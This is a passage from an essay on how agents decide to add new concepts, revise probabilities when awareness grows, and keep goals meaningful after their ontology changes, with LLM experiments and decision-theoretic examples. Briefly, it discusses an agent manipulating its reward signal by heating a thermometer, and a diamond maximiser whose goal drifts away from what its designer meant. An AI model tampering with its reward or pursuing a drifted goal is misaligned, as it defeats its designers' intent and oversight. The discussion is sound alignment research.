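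Ten of the 13 models never chose to enlarge in the cases where enlarging was best, but the anomalies still affected the models' predictions. When the models were asked to predict labels instead, their predictions moved towards the interval rule in 53 to 65 percent of those cases. This is not evidence that they had learned the rule, because their predictions also changed at positions where the interval and the threshold agree. A learner that tries to explain the anomalies by moving the threshold makes the same mistake.

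In another version of the task, the prompt stated how much each prediction would improve if the model enlarged. Eleven of the 13 models responded to that number but gave the price a weight between −0.28 and 0.22, where 1 is correct, and treated the horizon much the same way. When Li and colleagues let three models (Qwen 3 8B and two versions of OLMo 3 Think) reason at length before answering, the models' weights on the price rose to 1.12, 0.99 and 0.85. Their weights on the horizon were also close to correct, at 1.24, 0.97 and 0.74.

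Reasoning did not enable the models to work out from the record what they would gain by enlarging. Only Qwen 3 8B finished its reasoning on that version of the task, typically after about 14,000 tokens (word fragments). It chose to enlarge in 18 of 228 cases where the true rule was an interval and in 8 of 229 matching cases where the rule was a threshold. The reference policy enlarged in about half of the interval cases. In its reasoning, Qwen nearly always treated the anomalies as departures from a single boundary, and the words "interval" and "block" appeared in under 1 percent of its answers. In a separate test without reasoning, the prompt described all four causes of failure and their frequencies. Qwen's average probability of enlarging then rose from 1.5 to 71 percent when chance was the only cause of failure, and was no higher when there was an interval to find.

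Models with 32 billion parameters took better account of the price when the prompt stated the gain, but they still could not tell from the record when enlarging would be worthwhile. None of these experiments tested the strongest current models, which are far more capable, so the results give little evidence of what a leading system would do.

In related work on larger models, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*) gave seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, mathematics exams in which each question had a stated point value and all the questions shared one token budget. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of tokens for the later ones. The correlation between a question's value and the effort a model spent on it was between 0 and 0.11. Qwen 3 8B, which took part in both studies, could weigh a stated gain against what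 it had to give up when asked to, but it did not ration its own reasoning in the same way. An agent deciding whether to enlarge its ontology needs both abilities, because searching for a concept uses the same resources as the rest of its thinking.

### Information, computation and decisions

Howard's formula concerns information from outside the agent, but adding a concept can be useful without any new information. If the robot has a log of delivery times that its model ignores, it can discover the evening pattern by doing more computation on that log. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes this as extending Howard's question to information that comes from thinking. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) reports that James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed in 1968 that an agent should choose its computations by how much they are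 likely to improve its decisions.

The Structural Revision Environment rewards accurate probabilities, but most agents need to choose actions. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that when the score is the logarithm of the predicted probability, the value of a single computation equals the information it provides. When the agent is choosing an action, the most informative computation may have only a tiny fraction of the best computation's value.

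Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for an accepted cup and −0.4 for a refused one. An evening cup then has an expected reward of ⅓ × 1 − ⅔ × 0.4, or about 0.07, so the robot should keep bringing it. Adding the concept of evening would still remove 0.276 bits of surprise per delivery, but it wouldn't change what the robot does. If the reward for a refused cup is −1, the robot should stop bringing coffee in the evening, and the concept raises its reward by an average of 0.1 per delivery.

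*Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (Poh and Horvitz, 2013; first published in 1993) gives an early version of this calculation for changes to a model. Poh and Horvitz take the expected improvement in the decision and subtract the effort of working out the refinement and the extra computing that the refined model needs. In one example, a host who is choosing between an indoor and an outdoor party considers splitting "rain" into "downpour" and "drizzle". The best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0. The paper prints the value of the distinction as 0.3008, but this must be a slip, because no decision in the example is worth more than 0.63 on average. The paper's formula gives 0.0008, which almost any effort or extra computing would outweigh.

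An agent that considers one addition at a time can miss concepts that are useful only together. Hay and colleagues show that an agent which values each computation as if it were the last tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes several. *Learning to select computations* (2017) notes that this shortcut is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the previous one, but a second concept can help more than the first. For example, an owner might refuse coffee in the evening when alone and in the morning when there are guests. If all four situations are equally common, neither time of day nor the presence of guests predicts refusals on its own, so a robot that tests one variable at a time will reject both, even though together they predict every refusal.

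### Pricing a concept nobody has thought of

The learner in the artificial world never has to invent the interval rule. It spends some computation and receives a model that contains every possible interval, correctly weighted. It also knows the horizon and how much computation the larger model requires. A real agent has to estimate all of these, and it may search for a concept without finding one. The computation required is uncertain because it depends on how the agent has organised what it already knows. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that writes its model of a puzzle game as a computer program. When one local rule of the game changed, a flexible program generally needed less rewriting than one organised around fixed types of object. The most demanding revisions came from types the agent had adopted too early. The artificial world accounts only for computation, but a new concept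 can also unsettle an agent's goals.

The policy that only counts anomalies estimates whether enlarging will be worthwhile from how many positions have shown anomalies and how many of those anomalies recurred, without calculating what an interval would predict. It lost only 0.24 nats per run on average, so an agent can decide fairly well whether to start searching before it knows what it will find. But Li and colleagues derived this policy from 200,000 simulated runs, a quarter of which contained an interval rule. A real agent would need comparable experience of how often such anomalies had led to a useful concept. Poh and Horvitz see the same need and suggest collecting statistics on earlier refinements.

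When Li and colleagues varied the number of possible rules, by giving the larger family between 16 and 120 intervals, the reference policy did not consistently enlarge earlier or later. With more than 16 intervals, it took longer to settle on the right one. An agent can therefore begin a search in response to its failures and require more evidence before it adopts a particular result.

The agent can also limit how much effort it puts into enlarging its ontology. Poh and Horvitz report that no added variable can be worth more than perfect information. For the coffee robot, perfect forecasts would remove 0.811 bits of surprise per delivery, so with 20 deliveries left, no new concept can save more than about 16 bits. Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. If testing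 a candidate variable costs half a bit, the robot should expect to test no more than about 32 variables.

A harder problem is that an agent normally calculates the value of information with its current model. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* that this can hide a missing concept indefinitely. In their example, an agent can run either of two experiments. Its model has one unknown parameter, which affects only the first experiment, and predicts that the second will average zero. If the second averages something else, an agent that always chooses the experiment it expects to learn most from will keep repeating the first and never discover the error. Similarly, a robot whose model omits the time of day sees no reason to prefer an evening delivery to a morning one.

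Ma and colleagues built a system that proposes a change to its model together with an experiment to test whether the change is necessary. In 400 simulated physical systems, it identified the missing mechanism 89.5 percent of the time and fitted 46 candidate models per system. A method that began with a large fixed library, instead of choosing which additions to consider, fitted 422 models per system and succeeded 77 percent of the time.

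The changes still came from a fixed list of types, such as an outside force or a dependence on the past. In another 200 systems, the true mechanism was not on the list. The method could not produce a new kind of concept, but it correctly reported that its list was insufficient in 88 percent of these systems and wrongly endorsed a mechanism in 5.5 percent.

An agent in that position can ask someone. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) describes a learner that discovers relevant factors it had never considered. The learner reviews the structure of its model only occasionally, for example after 100 trials or when it learns of a new factor. If it cannot find anything a factor affects, it can ask a human expert to name one effect instead of widening its search. The coffee robot could ask its owner why the last cup came back, which may well take less effort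 than testing 64 variables.

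## Assigning probability to a newly conceived hypothesis

Suppose the robot does ask, and the owner replies that some people's taste for coffee changes with the time of day. The robot had never considered this hypothesis, and must give it a probability before weighing it against noise. Bayes' rule cannot supply that probability. Having no probability for a hypothesis is also different from giving it a probability of zero. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that an agent that gives an event zero probability would bet everything it owns against the event, whereas an agent that has never conceived of the event has no opinion about it.

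Philosophers and economists call this change awareness growth. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could factor the possibility into a decision without further evidence or reflection. By this definition, a person who forgets to consider health when choosing a career is unaware of it, just as early industrialists were unaware of a global greenhouse effect because they had no concept of one. An agent can expect its awareness to grow, but it can't predict which possibilities it will become aware of, because it would have to think of them to predict them.

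### Keeping the old ratios

An agent's awareness can grow by refinement, which splits a possibility it already had, or by expansion, which adds one that lies outside all of them. Suppose the robot thinks a cup was returned because the coffee was too strong, because it was too cold, or because the owner wasn't thirsty. Splitting "too cold" into "the machine ran cool" and "the cup cooled on the stairs" is a refinement. Realising that the cup might have tasted of detergent is an expansion.

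The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for both cases in 2013 and called it reverse Bayesianism. If $P$ gives the agent's probabilities before its awareness grows and $P^+$ gives them afterwards, then for any two of the old possibilities $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} .$$

The philosopher Richard Bradley defends a similar rule. The old possibilities keep their probabilities after a refinement, but after an expansion those probabilities all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new possibility.

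| Explanation | Before | After the refinement | After the expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strong | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Too cold | 30% | 30% (machine 10%, stairs 20%) | 27% |
| Not thirsty | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Taste of detergent | – | – | 10% |

Once the robot has chosen the 10 percent, the rule determines the first three figures in the last column, but it doesn't determine the 10 percent itself. That choice can decide whether the evening hypothesis ends up more likely than not. The record multiplies the odds of two refusal rates against one by 493. If the robot starts the new hypothesis at 1 percent, it ends at 5 to 1 in favour, and if it starts at 0.1 percent, it ends at 2 to 1 against.

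Schipper also shows that a little doubt about the old probabilities can change their ratios when awareness grows. Suppose an agent is 99 percent confident that two possibilities are equally likely and gives 1 percent to the view that one is twice as likely as the other. It acts on whichever view is most probable, as in Ortoleva's threshold rule. When its awareness grows, the first view might extend to the new possibilities in 100 different ways, each with a probability of 0.99 percent, while the second extends in only one way and keeps its 1 percent. The agent then switches to the second view, although it has learned nothing that supports it. An agent that averaged over the views instead of picking one would hardly change the ratio.

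### When the new possibility bears on the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object that a new possibility can change the relative probability of old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. This possibility, which you had not thought of, makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship.

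Their example of a refinement concerns a cinema that will show a foreign-language film, either a thriller or a comedy. Suppose you first consider the two equally likely. It then occurs to you that the language may be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose easy language, which you associate with thrillers. If you give easy language a probability of 80 percent, and expect 70 percent of easy films and 30 percent of difficult ones to be thrillers, the probability of a thriller rises from 50 percent to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 percent.

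Defenders of the rule could say that you were just correcting careless reasoning, since you already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you could not have drawn the inference without the idea of language difficulty. Another defence divides the change into two steps, in which you first add the new possibility while keeping the old ratios, and then learn something that alters them. But nothing happens between the steps for you to learn from. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratio between two old possibilities should stay fixed only when the new one is irrelevant to comparing them.

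Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, gives two cases that this restriction cannot handle. In one, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. Someone is singing in the shower, and you think it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Before this, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had the same probability, so if their ratio stays fixed, the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero. In the other case, you are about to toss a fair ten-pence coin and believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

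| | Landlord, or heads | Bob, or lion | Other tenant, or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cases, before | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Singer, afterwards | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Coin, afterwards | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The last two rows are examples of sensible responses. The landlord and Bob should remain equally likely, and so should heads and tails, so Stonehenge's probability should come only from the lion's. Yet the two cases have the same form and start with the same numbers. The restricted rule gives the right answer for the singer but makes tails more likely than heads for the coin. Mahtani argues that the difference must come from attitudes you already had towards the possibility you weren't consciously considering. A first-time visitor to a communal flat would be mildly surprised to hear of another tenant, while a close friend of the household would be astonished, although neither had thought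 of it before.

The standard arguments for Bayes' rule give little guidance here. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew adapts six of them. Four place no real limit on how an agent may revise its probabilities. The other two require it to keep its old probabilities after a refinement but leave it free after an expansion, and they apply only while the agent still trusts those old probabilities. Pettigrew thinks becoming aware of a new possibility can reasonably destroy that trust. Someone who divides their belief equally between a politician's being liberal, centrist or conservative, and then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, might prefer to give each of the four positions a quarter, reasoning that they would have started that way if they had known all four. This raises their probability for "liberal" from a third to a half.

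### Reserving probability for the unknown

An agent could prepare for an expansion by setting aside some probability for "something I have not thought of", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesians need this hypothesis. Their theory requires the probabilities of all possibilities to add up to one, so if the agent's list is incomplete, the remaining probability must go to the catch-all. Every expansion is then a refinement, meaning that it divides a possibility the agent already had into narrower ones. For example, a person who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel, a collection of poems or something else, and then thinks of short stories, can split "something else" into "short stories" and "something else again" without taking any probability from novels or poems.

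This would also explain why Mahtani's two cases differ. A visitor who had reserved some probability for an unknown singer could draw the new tenant's share from that, leaving the landlord and Bob equally likely. Someone who had reserved a little probability for an unfamiliar design on the tails side could draw Stonehenge's share from that, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

Pettigrew describes a betting argument that supports such a reserve. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of one third to each of three labels for a politician: "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative". It will pay £1 for a bet on each label that returns £3 if that label is correct. After buying all three bets, it breaks even if one of the labels is correct but loses £3 if the politician is a leftist. The agent has accepted a possible loss with no possible gain because it treated an incomplete list as complete.

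Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of "everything else" when it doesn't grasp the whole from which it would subtract what it knows. De Canson replies that people reason all the time about things they barely understand. A layperson told that the candidates for a fundamental theory of physics are supersymmetry, quantum gravity or something else may understand the first two no better than the third. People can also have good grounds for reserving a high probability for "everything else". If the friend who wrapped the book loves experimental literature, for example, it probably isn't an ordinary novel.

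The catch-all causes more trouble when data arrive, because it assigns them no definite probability. Suppose the robot had given 5 percent to an unknown pattern and 95 percent to a single refusal rate. If the unknown pattern predicted every outcome perfectly, the 40 deliveries would raise its probability to practically 100 percent. If it predicted no better than a coin toss, the same deliveries would cut its probability to 0.2 percent. The robot cannot choose between these figures without specifying the pattern. A prior with unlimited categories avoids the problem only because its designer has already decided what a new category predicts.

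The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn suggest leaving the catch-all's probability indefinite and comparing only the stated hypotheses. The robot could then judge how much better a model with two rates is than a model with one, but not how likely it is that both are wrong. According to Steele and Stefánsson, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin instead base the reserve on how often the agent has overlooked things before. If 3 of the robot's last 10 households had habits that depended on a variable it lacked, it could reserve about 30 percent without knowing what the next such variable will be. This approach seems more useful for an agent deciding whether to search for a new concept, provided it has kept such a record.

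### Counting the same data twice

An agent often thinks of a hypothesis because of the data it is trying to explain. If the robot notices that 8 of its 12 evening cups came back, it may find the evening hypothesis convincing enough to give it even odds. If it then multiplies those odds by the Bayes factor from the same 40 deliveries, it gets odds of 493 to 1. This counts the deliveries twice, because the robot chose the even odds after seeing them. If "evening" had been one of 64 equally likely candidates from the start, the correct odds would have been 7.7 to 1.

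A hypothesis constructed to fit the data shows how badly this can go wrong. "The owner was bound to refuse exactly these ten deliveries" gives the record a probability of 1, about 35 billion times the probability under the single-rate model. However, there are about 1.1 trillion such hypotheses, one for every way the 40 deliveries could have turned out. If they equally share a prior probability equal to that of the single-rate model, the one that fits ends up about 32 times less probable than that model.

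One remedy is for the agent to ask what probability it should have given the hypothesis before it saw any data, and then apply all the data once. *Open-minded updatelessness*, an essay about how AI systems should handle commitments when they think of new possibilities, recommends this reset. Pettigrew's voter did this by asking how they would have divided their belief at the outset. The reset can change the old ratios, so an agent that uses it can't follow reverse Bayesianism as a general rule. It is also hard to do honestly, because an agent that has seen the record can't easily judge how plausible "evening" would have seemed without it. The essay leaves open which principles should set these earlier probabilities.

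Another remedy is to use the old data only to suggest the hypothesis and test it on new data. Weinstein's plan for the robot did this by ignoring the 8 refusals that had suggested "evening". This approach is safer if the robot doesn't trust its own hindsight, but it takes longer and discards real evidence, since old data can support a new idea. For example, Mercury's orbit was already known, but it supported general relativity because the theory had no adjustable parameters that Einstein could have tuned to fit it.

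### How people respond to an unforeseen event

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) tested whether people keep the old probability ratios when they discover a new outcome. In the first experiment, 344 students watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each, and estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters then revealed a hidden second urn and emptied its 15 balls into the first. Each new ball was worth 15 tokens for some participants and 375 for others. About half of the participants had heard that the original urn contained exactly two prizes, and the rest that new balls might be added.

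The true probabilities of the old prizes fell from 40 to 32 percent and from 60 to 48 percent. Participants lowered their estimates by about 8 to 10 percentage points for the first and 11 to 14 for the second, and the ratio between the two estimates changed by less than 0.04 on average in all four conditions. The exception was the group that had been warned and then saw the high prize. Its average ratio barely changed, but 61 of its 100 members shifted the ratio in one direction and only 29 in the other, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

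Few participants reserved probability for unknown possibilities. They could give estimates that added up to less than 100 percent, but only 10 of the 344 did so before the surprise, and 44 did afterwards. These figures may understate how many people suspected a further surprise, because some may have made their estimates add up to 100 out of habit.

In a second experiment, 174 students drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns and, after every draw, estimated the probability of each colour seen so far and of any other colour. The ratios again showed no significant change when a new colour appeared. But participants gave the new colour and the remaining unknown ones a higher total probability than they had previously given "any other colour". In an earlier version of the study, Becker and colleagues report that about a third of participants still expected an unseen colour after 30 draws.

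The design of these experiments favours reverse Bayesianism. Pouring new balls into an urn can't change the proportions of the old ones, so keeping their ratio is correct, and nothing in the task resembles the surprise party. The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), adds a situation in which the old regime may have been replaced, and participants in that situation eventually abandoned their old model for a completely different one.

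### When someone else chooses what to reveal

An agent that revises its probabilities whenever it thinks of something new gives others a way to influence it. *Open-minded updatelessness* illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight. One driver, Alice, faces an opponent who moves first but can predict exactly how she will respond. If she is committed to driving straight whatever happens, an ordinary opponent foresees this and swerves.

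Alice is playing chicken and has never considered that her opponent might be reckless and keep going whatever she does. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to her, swerving while the opponent keeps going is worth −1, and a crash is worth −10. If the probability of a reckless opponent is $q$, keeping going is worth $(1-q)-10q$ on average, and being ready to swerve is worth −1. She should therefore be ready to swerve if $q$ is above 2/11, or about 18 percent. When her opponent keeps going, she thinks of recklessness for the first time, gives it a probability of one half, and swerves. An ordinary opponent who foresaw this would keep going deliberately to make her consider that possibility.

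Alice could protect herself by ignoring any possibility that would make her exploitable, but then she would crash into every reckless driver. The essay accepts the risk of exploitation for this reason. If Alice had known about reckless drivers from the beginning, she would have chosen to swerve anyway, and ordinary opponents would have taken advantage of that too. A critic replied that this does not solve the original problem, because opponents can still compete to commit to strange strategies and make sure Alice finds out.

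The coffee robot faces a subtler version of this, in which every fact it hears is true. A seller of white mugs could search the delivery record for distinctions that happen to fit and mention only the one that favours white mugs. The robot should discount the suggestion as it would a result of its own search. To do so, it has to estimate how many distinctions the seller tried, a number the seller has no reason to disclose.

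## What happens to an agent's goals when its ontology grows

Suppose the robot weighs the evidence correctly and adds a concept of evening. Its forecasts improve at once, but its instructions become unclear. The designer, who also thought in terms of a single refusal rate, had told it to keep that rate at or below 30 percent. The robot now has two rates, 67 percent in the evening and 7 percent earlier in the day. It meets the target if the rate is calculated over all deliveries (25 percent), but misses it if the rates for the two periods are averaged (37 percent). If each period has to meet the target separately, the evening rate is far too high. With a single rate, all three readings gave the same result, so the designer never had to choose between them.

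Enlarging an agent's ontology takes computation. It can also improve the agent's predictions while leaving it with a goal that no longer has a definite meaning.

### De Blanc's translation between models

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an ontological crisis. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to reinterpret its goal before it can plan.

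A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which remain available whatever the agent believes about the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc objects that people care about changes in the world. The signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it, for example by heating a thermometer if it cares only about the reading.

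De Blanc instead translates the goal by comparing how the two models behave. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. The matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and the matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one. The goal assigns a utility to every state of the old model.

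The method looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to. A second map, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse, goes the other way. To test the pair, start from a new state, translate it with $\phi$, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate that result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The answer should match the new model's own prediction. The same test runs in the opposite direction, and translated states should also produce the right sensor readings. The best maps minimise the total mismatch,

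$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}),$$

where $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns. The paper prints an extra map in each of the two sensor terms. This must be a slip, because the sizes of the matrices would not match, and the paper's own description fits the version given here.

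In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search from random starting points found several different solutions. The best of ten runs produced this map:

| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Utility |
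|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. But if it had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would give new cell 4 a utility of 1 and new cell 3 a utility of about 0.5, and we can't tell from the original goal whether that is right. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the four old cells, but the new middle cell returns to itself only 28 percent of the time.

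De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc. It covers only finite models with the same sensors and actions, and the computation becomes infeasible for large ones. A deeper weakness is that it compares only how states behave. Suppose two rooms look identical, the agent's only action takes it from one to the other, and its goal is to be in the first. A map that swaps the rooms scores exactly as well as one that keeps them in place, so the method doesn't determine which room the agent should want. More generally, the method translates goals by matching states with similar predictions, but people may care about a difference that has very little effect on predictions.

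### Diamonds and carbon-13

A standard thought experiment gives an agent the seemingly unambiguous goal of making as much diamond as possible. Diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms. If the agent's model treats atoms as basic objects, its designer can write a rule that counts carbon atoms bonded this way. But once the agent learns that atoms have parts, its model may contain no object called "carbon" for the rule to count. A sensible agent would identify carbon atoms as those whose nuclei have six protons, but nobody has a general procedure that reliably makes such identifications. The same problem can arise without new physics if the agent finds a more efficient way to represent materials it already knows.

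Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, considers a smaller version of the problem. Suppose the agent has only encountered carbon-12, and its training examples label carbon-12 diamonds as good and everything else as bad. It then obtains some carbon-13, which has the same six protons but one more neutron. Both "any carbon in diamond form is good" and "only carbon-12 in diamond form is good" fit every training example. The agent could prefer the first rule because it is shorter, but it would then be making an assumption about its designer's wishes that the examples do not support.

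The learner that had to choose between an interval and an exception could settle the choice by waiting for the label at position 16. But measuring carbon-13 will only teach the diamond agent how carbon-13 behaves, and to find out whether carbon-13 counts toward its goal, the agent needs evidence about what its designer wants.

Armstrong argues that a richer goal can supply some of that evidence. If the diamonds are for wedding rings, carbon-13 will do. If the designer also values beauty, carbon-13 is probably fine, but a designer obsessed with purity might reject it. The designer may also have views about how to extend their own preferences. Armstrong therefore thinks that the right extension depends on values and that no formula for comparing models can determine it. This seems right for carbon-13, but de Blanc's corridor example suggests that a formula can handle some easy cases.

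### Model splintering and value splintering

In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Armstrong describes model splintering as the breakdown of the concepts on which someone has built a goal. His example from physics is the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Value splintering occurs when this breakdown leaves the goal itself without a definite meaning. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use the title term for the ability to extend a concept safely from the setting that defined it to a more general one, and they argue that AI systems need this ability to remain aligned with human values.

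The difference between the two kinds of splintering can be made exact. Let $R$ be the old reward function and let $q$ turn a new description into an old one by dropping whatever the old ontology could not express. A new reward function $R^*$ is an acceptable extension if

$$R^*(e)=R(q(e))$$

in every situation $e$ of the kind the old model covered. The goal splinters when several simple extensions pass this test but disagree about situations the agent can now bring about.

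Adding a concept often does no such damage. If the robot's goal is to have the owner accept as many cups as possible, it can still count accepted cups after it starts to distinguish evenings. But the target of a 30 percent refusal rate does splinter. Human concepts can also splinter over centuries. "Honour" has come to cover reputation, personal integrity, chastity and obedience to a code, and a machine told in antiquity to increase people's honour would now have to choose among these meanings.

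### An agent that never leaves its ontology

One could object that a consistent Bayesian agent never has an ontological crisis. If its prior and its goal use the same concepts, the goal is defined under every hypothesis the agent can believe. The agent may predict badly, or find a complicated way to describe its observations in the old terms, but its goal still applies.

Bayes' rule cannot add a concept, so an agent that learns only by Bayes' rule keeps a definite goal, but that goal may stop referring to what its designer meant. For example, a diamond-making agent with unlimited computing power might have only hypotheses that describe worlds of indivisible atoms. Quantum experiments would not fit any simple world of that kind. The simplest hypothesis left might be that the agent's camera is connected to a gigantic computer, itself built of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics.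 The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world outside the computer, instead of making the diamonds its designer had in mind.

A more flexible agent can fail in a similar way if it accepts the new physics but its goal cannot distinguish between outcomes there. Let $\varepsilon$ be the small probability it still gives to a world of basic atoms, and let $c$ be the constant utility it gives to everything else. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

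$$\mathbb E[U\mid a]=\varepsilon\,\mathbb E[U\mid a,\text{basic atoms}]+(1-\varepsilon)\,c .$$

The last term is the same for every action, so the agent acts as if it were certain that atoms are basic, even if $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion.

The objection also doesn't cover most of the agents discussed here. A bounded agent that examines its residuals and adds a variable does leave its old ontology, and it then has to decide what its goal means in the new one.

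### Natural latents

Some concepts are much more likely than others to survive a change of ontology. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove under what conditions one agent can be certain that another agent's model contains the information in the first agent's concept, whatever that model is. They have in mind two people, a person and an AI system, or an old scientific theory and its successor, but the two agents could also be one agent before and after it enlarges its ontology.

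Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two things that both agents observe, such as measurements from two parts of a container of gas. Each agent explains the connection between them with a latent variable $\Lambda$ of its own. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so everything they have in common goes through $\Lambda$.
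- **Redundancy:** $X_1$ alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium very nearly meets both conditions. Any sizeable part of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed states of parts that are far enough apart are unrelated.

The theorem assumes that both agents agree on the joint distribution of $X_1$ and $X_2$ and that both of their latent variables satisfy mediation. The first agent can then guarantee that its latent variable is a function of the second agent's if and only if its own is natural. Naturalness is sufficient because $X_1$ and $X_2$ each contain the value of a natural latent variable, and the second agent's variable must contain this value to account for everything they share. Naturalness is necessary because the second agent could use $X_1$ itself as its latent variable. This satisfies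 mediation, because once $X_1$ is known it cannot vary with $X_2$. The second agent could also use $X_2$. The first agent's variable is a function of the second agent's in both cases only if it can be worked out from either observation alone.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) contains an example small enough to check by hand. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random, from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. The topic is a natural latent variable, because any one word reveals it and the words are independent once it is known. An agent that has no concept of a topic might instead remember the first word and use it to predict the others. The topic can still be inferred from the word it remembers.

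Real concepts usually meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell show that if mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, the second agent's variable leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about the first agent's. Suppose the coffee robot has no clock but receives its records in batches, and each batch comes either entirely from evenings or entirely from earlier in the day. If three pairs of batches in ten come from evenings, the robot starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about which kind a pair is. Seeing a single delivery still leaves 0.61 bits, so "evening" is far from natural over single deliveries. Seeing a batch of ten leaves only 0.04 bits. The robot might later discover that what matters to the owner is the number of hours until bedtime. If the new theory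 makes the same predictions about the batches and explains why paired batches resemble each other, it must leave at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about "evening".

### When the predictions no longer agree

The theorem's assumption about predictions is hard to satisfy after a discovery, because an agent normally enlarges its ontology when the old one has predicted badly. The single-rate robot expected any two large batches of deliveries to show the same refusal rate, so "the owner's refusal rate" was a natural latent variable in its model. But evening batches show a much higher rate than earlier ones. The old and new models disagree about those batches, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the refusal rate, the concept the designer used to state the goal.

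Wentworth and Lorell therefore apply their result to an old theory's concepts only to the extent that the theory correctly predicted the relevant parts of the world, as Newton's theory of gravity still does for most purposes. The two models need not agree about everything, so a goal can survive a discovery if it depends on concepts from an area where the old predictions still hold. This is useful to a designer choosing how to state a goal, but it helps much less with the concept that failed.

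There may also be no suitable concept, because an exact natural latent variable requires a quantity that each observation determines with certainty and that accounts for all of the dependence between them. Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that the new model contains the information. The agent still has to find that information and decide how to treat carbon-13.

### Condensation

A natural latent variable is a single shared concept, but most goals depend on many concepts at several levels. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with whole systems of concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025), a review of the theory, explains it using the example of an information desk. The clerks keep the answers to a known list of questions in notebooks, and they tag each notebook with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk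 fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize how much text the clerk has to fetch.

This aim differs from compression, which tries to make the whole library short and may leave it unreadable until someone unpacks all of it. Condensation rewards putting shared information in a notebook of its own. Kirchner's three words show how the scoring works. A visitor asks for one or more of the words, and the table gives the number of bits the clerk must read:

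| How the notebooks are organised | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word stored whole | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic stored once and tagged with all three words | 2 | 3 | 4 |
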